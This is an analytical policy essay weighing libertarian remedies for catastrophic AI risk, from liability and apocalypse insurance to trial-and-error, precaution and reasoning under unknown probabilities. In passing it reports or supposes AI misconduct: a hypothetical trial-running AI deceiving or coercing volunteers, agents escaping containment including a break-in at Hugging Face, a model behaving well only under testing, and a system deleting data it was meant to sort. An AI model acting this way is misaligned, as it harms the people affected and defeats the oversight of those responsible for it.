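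A libertarian could accept the complaint about limited liability and propose ending the privilege, which would require no new agency. Victims of Ball's cyberattack could then perhaps recover most of their losses, because Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and are worth trillions of dollars. But few ordinary savers would buy shares if they could lose their houses as a result, and the change would probably leave AI development to a handful of giant companies and people with few assets to lose.

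The same article suggests making executives and directors personally liable under civil and criminal law if they certify a model as safe without due care. This follows Friedman's reasoning that prison can punish people beyond what they can pay in fines, and it may be the best way to deter a manager who expects to have sold his shares before anything goes wrong. But a prison sentence doesn't grow with the damage either, so a manager could face the same thirty years whether he risks a hundred deaths or a million.

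### Paying for the risk in advance

Insurance is the usual remedy for defendants who can't pay, which is why states make drivers buy it. But a company has little reason to voluntarily insure strangers against harm it could never have paid for. At a fair price, full cover against a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage would cost $50 billion, while the company's own exposure is only $8 billion, so somebody would have to make it buy the policy. The insurer would also need $5 trillion, or the judgment-proof problem would move from the developer to the insurer.

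Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as likely to kill everyone, argues from libertarian premises for what he calls apocalypse insurance. He reasons that a factory owner whose lead dust is poisoning the child next door should pay for the damage, and that if the bill is high enough, the owner will switch to another metal or contain the dust. Soares regards it as a form of theft to gamble with other people's lives without being able to cover the loss, because the gambler keeps any winnings and leaves the losses to others.

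Ordinary insurance pays out after the harm occurs, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Soares would therefore have AI companies make payments now to everyone they endanger, with larger payments for more reckless behaviour. This is Nozick's scheme of paying everyone exposed to a risk, applied to the whole human race.

Suppose a company had to pay for the risk it imposes, with each life valued at $1 million, well below the figure American regulators use. With eight billion people in the world, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cost the company $8 billion, or $1 per person. A one-in-ten-thousand chance would cost $800 billion, Anthropic's entire value in Ball's example. A 1% chance would cost $80 trillion, a large part of what the world produces in a year. Only a company that could show its risk was tiny could afford to operate.

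It's hard to see who would set the probability. Soares suggests that a saner society might estimate the danger with large prediction markets, in which people bet money on future events. But nobody who bets on human extinction can collect the winnings, so the market price would be a poor measure of what traders believed. Insurers normally work from records of past losses, and there are none for this kind of catastrophe.

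Setting the price of a life is a more familiar problem. Courts do it whenever they award damages for a death, and Friedman observes that such awards would make no sense if we knew nothing about other people's losses. But courts make those awards after the death. If a company needs people's consent beforehand, some will ask for more than the average and a few will refuse at any price. A single refusal would stop the project. If refusals don't count, a judge or official has to impose a price, and an official who disliked AI could set one no company could pay. Many libertarians oppose licensing because they fear this kind of discretion.

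A developer might object that the scheme leaves out the benefits, and that if AI cures cancer, most people would accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk without being paid $100 for it. Nozick discusses a similar argument by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who thought that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because everyone gains the freedom to do the same. This is plausible for driving, since most people are both drivers and pedestrians, but less so for AI, since very few people will ever train a frontier model. Everyone else benefits from the products but also pays for them. Nozick adds that children who die from other people's risks never get a comparable benefit, and this applies equally to AI.

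Soares doesn't expect any government to adopt the scheme. He favours a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, enforced by states, and he offers the insurance idea to show that someone can want AI companies stopped without giving up libertarianism. He largely succeeds for people who share Nozick's view of risk. A follower of Rothbard would reply that the companies haven't yet committed an overt act against anyone and so owe nothing. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would see apocalypse insurance as a ban in practice, because no company could pay the premium, while anyone who doesn't would see it as a trivial tax.

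### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that ordinary courts hold AI developers strictly liable for harm their systems cause. When a system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. Weil's example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers, deceives or coerces people into taking part. The company can compensate the participants, but it evidently didn't know its system would act this way, and it might have found out through a far worse event. The punitive damages make the company pay for having taken that larger risk.

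Ball's figures show how this could work. At a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage, a company worth $800 billion escapes paying $4.2 trillion, an expected shortfall of $42 billion. If the same system has a 50% chance of causing a near miss that reaches a court, an award of $84 billion for the near miss would recover that shortfall on average. If the $10 billion precaution halves the chances of both the attack and the near miss, it now saves the company an average of $25 billion, the same amount it saves society, so the company will buy it.

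Weil's idea is better than apocalypse insurance because the payment follows an actual event, which gives the court some evidence about how the system behaves, and because the company is still solvent and can pay. No court can act after an extinction, so any effect Weil's remedy has must come beforehand.

But it depends on near misses coming before disasters. If the chance of a near miss is only 2%, the award in the same example would have to be $2.1 trillion, which the company again could not pay. The award exceeds the company's value once that chance falls below about 5%. For extinction, even a one-in-ten-thousand risk would require an award of $1.6 trillion, assuming lives are valued at $1 million each and there is a 50% chance of a near miss. Weil would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, which would help cover the smaller of these sums but not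 the largest.

Companies would also have a new reason to prevent near misses without preventing disasters. Suppose a developer trained a model to avoid small, visible misbehaviour, and this halved near misses but did not change the chance of a catastrophe. The developer would save $21 billion in expected damages, while society would gain nothing and might even be worse off, because it would have fewer warnings. A court could try to distinguish precautions that make a catastrophe less likely from those that only prevent near misses, but it would need to know a good deal about how these models work.

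Under Weil's proposal, a judge or jury would have to estimate how close an event came to catastrophe. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard this would be. A jury that shared Christiano's view of it as close to a takeover attempt might award billions, while one that shared the Breakthrough writers' doubts might award only the cost of the clean-up. The proposal also depends on someone suing, and a victim that does business with the developer may prefer to settle quietly, in which case no court would put a price on the danger.

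American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so a careful developer with bad luck would escape them unless judges or legislators changed the rule. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. For a near miss that did $10 million in damage, that suggests a limit of about $90 million, roughly a thousandth of the award in the example. Lawyers could argue that courts should also count the harm that nearly happened, as the Supreme Court has sometimes done. But a court that accepted this would have to multiply a very large potential loss by a very uncertain probability.

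A libertarian who dislikes regulators may not like this proposal much better, since it lets judges and juries do more of the second-guessing that Ball objects to. But it leaves companies free to build what they like, and a company whose systems never go wrong pays nothing. Among the remedies that need no licensing agency, it probably has the best chance of changing how a company behaves, provided that the danger first appears in smaller incidents.

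### What investors, insurers and customers can do

Defenders of the market think much of this pressure already exists. One of them, commenting on *Before Leviathan Wakes*, claimed that investors and insurers improve companies' governance and openness more efficiently than any statute could. The commenter also feared that a government review of models before release would be based on merely presumed harm, and might become full control under a later administration.

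Investors do have a reason to want precautions. If a precaution cuts the chance of ruin from 1% to 0.5%, an $800 billion company becomes worth about $4 billion more to its owners. But the earlier calculation already included this $4 billion. Pressure from the capital market is how that gain affects the company's decisions, so we can't count it as an additional incentive. A lender can lose only the loan, and an insurer only the amount of the policy. Investors, lenders and insurers lose no more if an attack does $5 trillion in damage than if it does $1 trillion.

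Insurers could do useful work within those limits. A company that wants cover has to let the insurer look at its procedures, and the insurer, unlike a government inspector, has its own money at stake if it does the job badly. Some reformers would give similar work to licensed private verifiers. But an insurer can also protect itself by excluding catastrophes from the policy, which is much easier than learning how to prevent them.

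Reputation may cover more cases, because customers can respond to a near miss without waiting for a court. A bank that reads about an AI agent breaking into another company's systems can change suppliers the next day. If enough customers did this, developers would lose a lot of money over small failures, much as Weil wants. But customers mostly care about their own safety. A business that chooses a cheaper but more dangerous model keeps all the savings, while other people bear nearly all of the added risk.

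According to the Common Dreams article, which relies on a Reuters report, Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The article also says that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. The expected valuation of about $2 trillion could mean that investors ignore such warnings or that they have already discounted for them. An investor who thought there was a one-in-four chance of losing everything would offer roughly a quarter less and could still buy. The warning gives investors, but not other people, a choice about whether to take the risk.

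A large pension fund or index fund has broader interests than most investors, because it owns a small piece of almost every listed company, including the banks, power companies and hospital chains that a cyberattack would hit. If the fund added up its losses across all of them, it would want the AI company to spend $10 billion to save the economy $25 billion. The article, however, predicts that once millions of households hold AI shares in their retirement savings, those investors will fight any attempt to slow development. Both could be true, since a fund might favour safeguards that are cheap relative to the damage and still oppose a pause that would cut the value of its shares. Such funds might also be unable to influence the company, because founders and early investors often keep control of the votes.

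The article also reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, and that it can't cancel about 80% of this. If so, the company would owe more than $400 billion even if it paused for safety. Commitments like these also make the company more fragile. If sales disappointed and its value fell from $800 billion to $200 billion, halving the chance of Ball's cyberattack would be worth only $1 billion to its owners. They would have less reason to pay for safety when they most needed to save money.

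## When learning from failure works and when it does not

Permissionless innovation, like Weil's damages for near misses, depends on small failures coming before large ones. Its defenders expect early failures to be small enough to survive and instructive enough to help prevent worse ones. A good deal of historical evidence supports them, but they disagree with safety advocates about whether advanced AI will follow the same pattern.

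### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes his opening distinction between two approaches to risk, "trial and error, and trial without error". Under trial and error, people try something, see what goes wrong and change it. Under trial without error, nobody may try anything until they can show it will do no harm. Wildavsky thought trial without error was self-defeating, because people mostly discover what is dangerous by trying things.

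Wildavsky liked the example of joggers, according to *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic essay on his work from the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Running strains the heart, and some joggers die while running. But joggers are less likely to die of heart disease than people who never exercise, so a ban on jogging would probably kill more people than it saved. Wildavsky concluded that people become safer by accepting some new risks.

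Trial and error also makes people richer, and richer people can buy better food, safer homes and more visits to the doctor. Wildavsky therefore wanted every safety rule, at a minimum, to save more people than it kills. The deaths a rule causes include those that occur because it made people poorer.

Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from unforeseen damage, to anticipation, his term for trying to predict and prevent dangers. Good hospitals, for example, prepare a city for most poisons, whereas a stockpiled antidote works against only one. He also distrusted public alarm. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, he argued that real dangers were unlikely to have risen so quickly in so many areas of life at once, and he suspected that people's perceptions had changed more than the dangers had.

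Adam Thierer applies similar reasoning to computing. In R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, he calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach because inventors must ask permission before they begin. He argues that if policy assumes the worst case, many good outcomes never happen. Such losses are easy to overlook because no one can identify the patients whom an undeveloped drug would have cured.

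Thierer would still restrict some technologies, such as weaponised robots. For most, he wants experiments to go ahead while targeted laws deal with particular abuses, according to the summary of his view in R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. In remarks reproduced by the campaign group Encode, he describes the American approach to computing as "ex-post and responsive in character". R Street Institute's *Our Gutenberg Moment* adds that AI companies already revise their safeguards as they learn. Thierer also disputes the assumption behind computation thresholds, which is that a more powerful system is necessarily more dangerous.

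He has kept to this position in his latest writing. In June 2026 he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the federal government's takedown of an Anthropic model as an escalation of intervention, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). In September he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing.

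Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026) goes further than Thierer. It endorses the advice of Mani Basharzad, a researcher at a British free-market think tank, that "We should do nothing about AI." Basharzad wants lawmakers to respond to AI's current effects rather than to predictions, and he points out that AI hardly shows up in productivity and employment statistics. Those statistics are relevant to forecasts of mass unemployment, but they are of very little use in judging the risk of catastrophe, because employment figures could look normal the day before an engineered epidemic.

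### How precaution creates risks

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a well-known example of each. The weak example, the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong example is the Wingspread statement of 1998, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

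The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but rejects the strong one. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) argues that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because every course carries some risk. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) likewise objects that "it leads in no directions at all". If a regulator demands years of tests on a new drug, it protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die while they wait. If it bans asbestos, builders turn to substitutes that have dangers of their own.

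Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how large these effects could be. A stricter limit would have cost more than $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from six a year to more than a hundred. But the expense might also cause deaths by making people poorer. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death ranged from $7 million to $50 million, so the limit might have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year. The net effect could range from nearly a hundred lives saved a year to 23 lost. He doesn't endorse any of these figures, and he notes that researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths.

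Anyone who wants to delay an AI model also has to count the benefits lost to the delay, because the model might have helped find a drug or repair a hospital's software. But Sunstein's argument doesn't favour permissionless innovation either. The strong precautionary principle requires inventors to prove that their work is safe, while permissionless innovation requires critics to prove that it is dangerous. When neither can be proved, the first rule blocks the work and the second allows it, regardless of which mistake would be worse.

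### What trial and error needs

Trial and error works when people survive the first failure, notice it, and can correct it faster than it spreads. A restaurant that serves bad oysters usually meets all three conditions. A few diners fall ill, they complain the next day, and the cook throws out the rest. If the oysters took twenty years to make anyone ill, the restaurant might poison thousands of people before anyone suspected the oysters.

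Noticing a failure is of little use if nobody acts on it. A reader commenting on an article by Gardner gives the example of the *Titanic*. The reader says that shipowners had spent decades removing safety features to save money, and that an earlier wreck that killed 500 people wasn't bad enough to change the rules.

Wildavsky knew that people can't learn from every failure. In *Searching for Safety*, he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thinks resilience is usually better. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had imagined a society with so little confidence, or in surroundings that seemed so precarious, that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe. Such a society would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". They were partly describing a loss of nerve, but their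 reasoning applies equally to a society whose surroundings really are that precarious.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom built a much larger argument on this exception by separating disasters that humanity can endure from those it can't. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by going through many of them, but nobody can learn from an extinction. He concluded that people must foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them.

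In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. They couldn't have kept the secret for long, because others would have found it too. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, today's world would contain about 8,000 such people.

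His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless society leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition:

- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes;
- the world has no reliable way to solve problems that need every country's cooperation;
- people have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

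Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

He explores an alarming remedy in which everyone would wear a camera and microphone around the neck, software would analyze the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks, so the calculation shows only that such a system might be affordable.

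*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which disputes the need for such surveillance, also criticises the urn, arguing that if each draw is independent of the last, no invention can make a later one safer, even though vaccines do this. Bostrom partly allows for the point by imagining strings that tie some balls together. He also says that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. The order of inventions then matters, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A libertarian can support faster work on protection without supporting any limit on other technologies.

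Advanced AI could violate all three conditions. If a system helped a small group start a pandemic, or took control of essential services, the first failure might not be survivable. If a model behaved well in tests and badly afterwards, nobody would notice the fault until it caused harm. People can copy software across the world in minutes, while courts and legislatures take months or years to respond.

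In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) accepts a narrower kind of precaution, arguing that it makes sense to guard against the worst case where catastrophe is possible. He gives two reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss is, and politicians put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. He also relies on the distinction between risks with known probabilities and those without. His earlier objection still applies to this principle, because a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, a long pause in AI research could delay the tools that would stop a natural pandemic.

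### Four technologies

| Technology | Survivable first failure | Noticed in time | Correction outruns spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Yes | Often not | Often not |
| Early aviation | Yes, for society | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered pathogen | Depends on severity | Perhaps too late | Probably not |
| AI model with published weights | So far | Partly | Not by recalling copies |

Printers spread errors that nobody could take back. In 1631 the king's printers in London printed a Bible that left "not" out of the commandment against adultery. The authorities fined the printers and tried to destroy the copies, but some still exist. Other failures were far worse. In the 1480s a German inquisitor published a manual for trying witches, and printers reissued it for nearly two centuries while European courts executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. Historians disagree about how much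 the book contributed. The judges didn't learn from the executions because they didn't regard them as mistakes.

Society was therefore bad at noticing and correcting the harms of printing, yet few people today would want to have stopped it. Society survived those harms, and later writers used printing to attack witch trials. Slow correction is tolerable when each failure leaves enough people alive and free to argue about it.

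Early aviation is a clearer example of successful learning from failure. In 1908 a propeller broke on an aeroplane flown by Orville Wright, and the crash killed his passenger, Thomas Selfridge. Wright worked out the cause and changed the design. There were very few aeroplanes in the world, so the fault could hardly spread. Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that "Safety is error correction", and that aviation and medicine progressed because talented people could openly find mistakes.

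Aviation also needed some rules set in advance. In 1926, when flying was still new, Congress provided for federal pilot licensing and aircraft certification. Learning from accidents could also fail at first. In 1954 a British airline resumed flights of the Comet jet after an unexplained crash, and another Comet broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then found metal fatigue. The two crashes killed 56 people, which was terrible for them and their families, but everyone else could still learn from what happened.

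An engineered pathogen could fail all three conditions. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* describes Australian researchers who altered a mousepox virus while trying to make a contraceptive for pest control. The new virus killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The accident was survivable because the virus doesn't affect humans, and the researchers noticed it straight away. They then published the work, and nobody can withdraw that knowledge.

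A human virus with a long incubation period could spread widely before doctors noticed it. If infections doubled every five days, a single case would become a billion in about 150 days, although immunity and caution would slow a real epidemic. The fastest coronavirus vaccines took about eleven months to go from the virus's genome to authorisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares two weapons, either of which a team of five semi-skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation probably doesn't last more than a few years.

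A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back, and Lawfare warns that policymakers may then have no way to fix a problem. Publication lets outside researchers study the model closely, which helps them notice faults, but the developer has no record of what a criminal does with the model at home. So far society has survived the failures of published models, and while their abilities are modest, it can learn from those failures as it did with printing. Learning from failure would be much harder with a published model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, as it is with the pathogen itself.

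A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can switch the model off and later switch it back on. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models in June 2026 and lifted the restriction within weeks.

### Whether people can learn fast enough

Defenders of permissionless innovation can fairly say that AI's failures have so far come in small steps. LawAI (2026) noted that in summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Society survived them all, and policymakers were discussing them in public by late August, which is how trial and error should work.

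But news of a failure doesn't always reach the people who could learn from it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Unclear reporting rules may be partly to blame. Aviation improved faster because other builders and pilots heard about each crash.

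The next step may also be larger than the last. Before the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or at most 8. The yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a fishing boat. Earlier successful tests hadn't revealed the mistake, because this design was new.

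Wide deployment should reveal many faults early, and Konwinski thinks broad participation is how people avoid catastrophic failure. This argument is strong for hosted models, because one user's report can lead to a repair for everyone on the same day, which is faster than even aviation can correct itself. When the weights are public, more people look for faults, but old copies keep circulating after someone finds one. Ordinary use is also a poor test for rare dangers, because a million people writing emails with a model won't discover whether it can help a skilled terrorist.

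Defenders gain new tools too. Lee's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly and set up a $100 million cybersecurity coalition alongside it. Thierer could cite this as a precaution a company took voluntarily. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models away from attackers may divert money from repairing vulnerable infrastructure.

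Better defences are a more convincing answer to cyberattacks than to disease. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, though many hospitals will be slow to install it. A vaccine needs factories, trials and people willing to take it, and the mousepox experiment showed that an altered virus may overcome vaccination. A discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds that a state with total surveillance needn't use it to stop epidemics, since it could stay rich and powerful without doing so. That is a reasonable doubt about Bostrom's remedy, but it doesn't solve the problem of vaccine delays.

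These replies mostly concern the pace of development. According to them, people can find faults and build defences as quickly as AI changes, and where they can't, a slower or staged release gives them more time. Irreversibility is a separate problem. Nobody can recover from extinction or recall published weights, however slowly the technology developed. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) cautions that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. It is more useful to ask whether people could restore what they lost, and at what cost. Publishing a weak model's weights is irreversible but does little harm.

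When a harm is irreversible and its size is unknown, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying for an option, meaning a chance to prevent the harm later. A developer that holds back a model's weights keeps this option, since it can still publish them next year. Suppose that publishing is worth $10 billion to society but has a 5% chance of enabling $400 billion in damage. Publishing at once loses $10 billion on average. If six months of testing costs $1 billion and reliably identifies a dangerous model, testing first gains $8.5 billion on average.

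If the developer instead hosts the model and can withdraw it after $10 billion in damage, immediate release gains $9 billion on average, even if withdrawal eliminates all the benefits. Trial and error is then better than waiting, as Wildavsky would expect. The case for delaying publication also depends on how good the tests are. If they catch only half of the dangerous models, waiting and then publishing whatever passes loses $1.25 billion on average, and society would do better if the developer never published the weights.

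## Acting on a risk whose probability is unknown

The case for testing a model before publishing its weights assumed a 5% chance of $400 billion in damage. Nobody has measured that chance for any real model. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction run from practically zero to more than 10%, and some sceptics think governments should ignore all of them.

### Where the estimates come from

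Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who quotes odds on a horse race, a government that forbids a company to publish a model owes an explanation, and "an expert told us 10%" is a poor one if the expert can't say where the 10% came from.

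Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Researchers have looked for a reference class for extinction by AI among extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

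A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how companies, governments and future software will behave.

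Estimates of the risk therefore rest on personal judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

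Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence that their forecasts of rare events are accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million predictions to show that the other forecaster was better.

The test mixes rare events with common ones, which makes the problem look more hopeless than it is. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. We can therefore identify people who exaggerate small risks if we have several hundred similar risks to check. We have none for extinction, so the missing reference class is the more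 serious difficulty.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They decline to examine reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether to ban something but a poor way to estimate how large a risk is.

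Others share their distrust of the numbers. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* proposes dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence, and Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, declines to give probabilities.

### Deciding without a reliable number

Aryeh Englander, a reader who replied to the essay on AI Snake Oil, asked whether the uncertainty also undermines the essay's own claims. The essay had said that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it's hard to see how the essay could be confident about this. Englander accepted its advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but he wanted them to help if the risk is high too.

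Law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, points out that policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He admits that AI is more uncertain than any of these, but thinks people can estimate the danger by dividing it into steps that have precedents. For example, AI systems already beat humans at chess and on many standardised tests. Some have pursued goals in ways their makers never intended, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. Humans have also driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

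Tokson would estimate the chance of each step and multiply the estimates, but this also multiplies their errors. Someone who gives the three steps chances of 90%, 60% and 50% gets a 27% chance of extinction, while someone who gives them 10%, 5% and 2% gets 0.01%. The exercise helps these two people see where they disagree, but a sceptic has no reason to accept either answer.

He also cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. In a large 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question. Many of the researchers contacted never answered, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest.

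Tokson's rule for such cases is maximin, under which a government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He applies it only where the risk of catastrophe is more than trivial. Without that condition, governments following maximin would have to prepare for an alien invasion. But an official needs at least a rough idea of a risk's probability to decide that it is more than trivial.

A more practical method is to ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a particular precaution to be worth its cost. People care about the probability of doom mainly because it affects what they would give up to reduce it, so a comment in Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends starting with this question. Suppose again that a cyberattack would do $5 trillion in damage, and that a government is considering three measures.

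| Measure | Cost | Effect on the chance of an attack | Worth the cost if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | $50 million | Reduces it by one hundredth | 0.1% |
| Technical safeguard | $10 billion | Halves it | 0.4% |
| Pause in development | $500 billion | Halves it | 20% |

An official who thinks the chance is 1% and another who thinks it is 10% should both support the disclosure law and the safeguard and oppose the pause. An official who refuses to estimate the chance still has to choose, and if he rejects the safeguard because of its cost, he is acting as though the chance were below 0.4%.

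Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows the effects of these measures either, and that some restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely. This is a strong objection to a pause, which might leave the field to less careful developers, but a weaker one to disclosure, which mostly gives people information. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that a stated probability at least lets others check who was right about AI's progress. Someone who says only that a danger is "speculative" is much harder to prove wrong.

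### Pascal's mugging

The larger the possible loss, the smaller the probability needed to justify a precaution. If the loss is the whole human future, almost any probability is enough to justify one. In *Rules for Robots*, an AI policy paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel calls this reasoning Pascal's mugging.

The name comes from a story by Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if Pascal gives a promise of $100 trillion a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kept, it is worth $100 on average, more than the $10 in his wallet. If Pascal is more doubtful, the mugger only has to promise more.

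If a government spent $100 billion on reducing the risk of extinction, the average cost per life saved would depend on how much the spending reduced that risk and on whether we count people who haven't been born. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that 10^16 people (ten million billion) could live in the future if humanity survives.

| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Cost per life, counting 8 billion people alive today | Cost per life, counting future people |
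|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $12,500 | 1 cent |
| 1 in a million | $12.5 million | $10 |
| 1 in a billion | $12.5 billion | $10,000 |

American agencies typically support a rule that costs around $10 million for each death it prevents. If we count future people, every programme in the table easily passes this test, and a programme that reduced the risk by one in a trillion would still roughly break even. Nobody could tell whether a programme had an effect that small. Broughel is right that this kind of argument can justify nearly any expense.

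But a reduction of one in a thousand is a bargain even if we count only people alive today. The case for it doesn't depend on a vast future population or a tiny probability, and a government that believed in it would be buying ordinary insurance. The charge of Pascal's mugging is therefore fair against only some arguments for AI safety.

The case for a policy depends on how much it would change the risk. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that a given person may have almost no chance of preventing a disaster even if it is likely. To answer Broughel, someone who believes in a 10% chance of doom also needs to show that the law they want would noticeably reduce that chance. A national government can probably do more than one donor or researcher, but a particular bill might still have no effect.

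*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* criticises people who use absurdly small probabilities to dismiss all work on existential risk, but also warns that speculative projects tend to do worse than their supporters' best estimates, since the project that looks best often does so because of a mistake. An official who hears that a programme will reduce the risk by one in a thousand should therefore assume the real figure is lower.

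Broughel would require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He still allows for precaution, and accepts that legal limits on access to some AI software would be reasonable if it would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. This is a large concession from a writer at one of Washington's most anti-regulatory think tanks, and it means that he and Dean Ball disagree partly about evidence.

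He is less convincing when he compares prevention with resilience. He lists eight possible situations and concludes that resilience should be the default, because it is the better choice in four of them and either might be better in the other four. But the four that favor resilience are those in which advanced AI is impossible, harmless or beyond anyone's power to prevent, and counting them doesn't show how likely they are.

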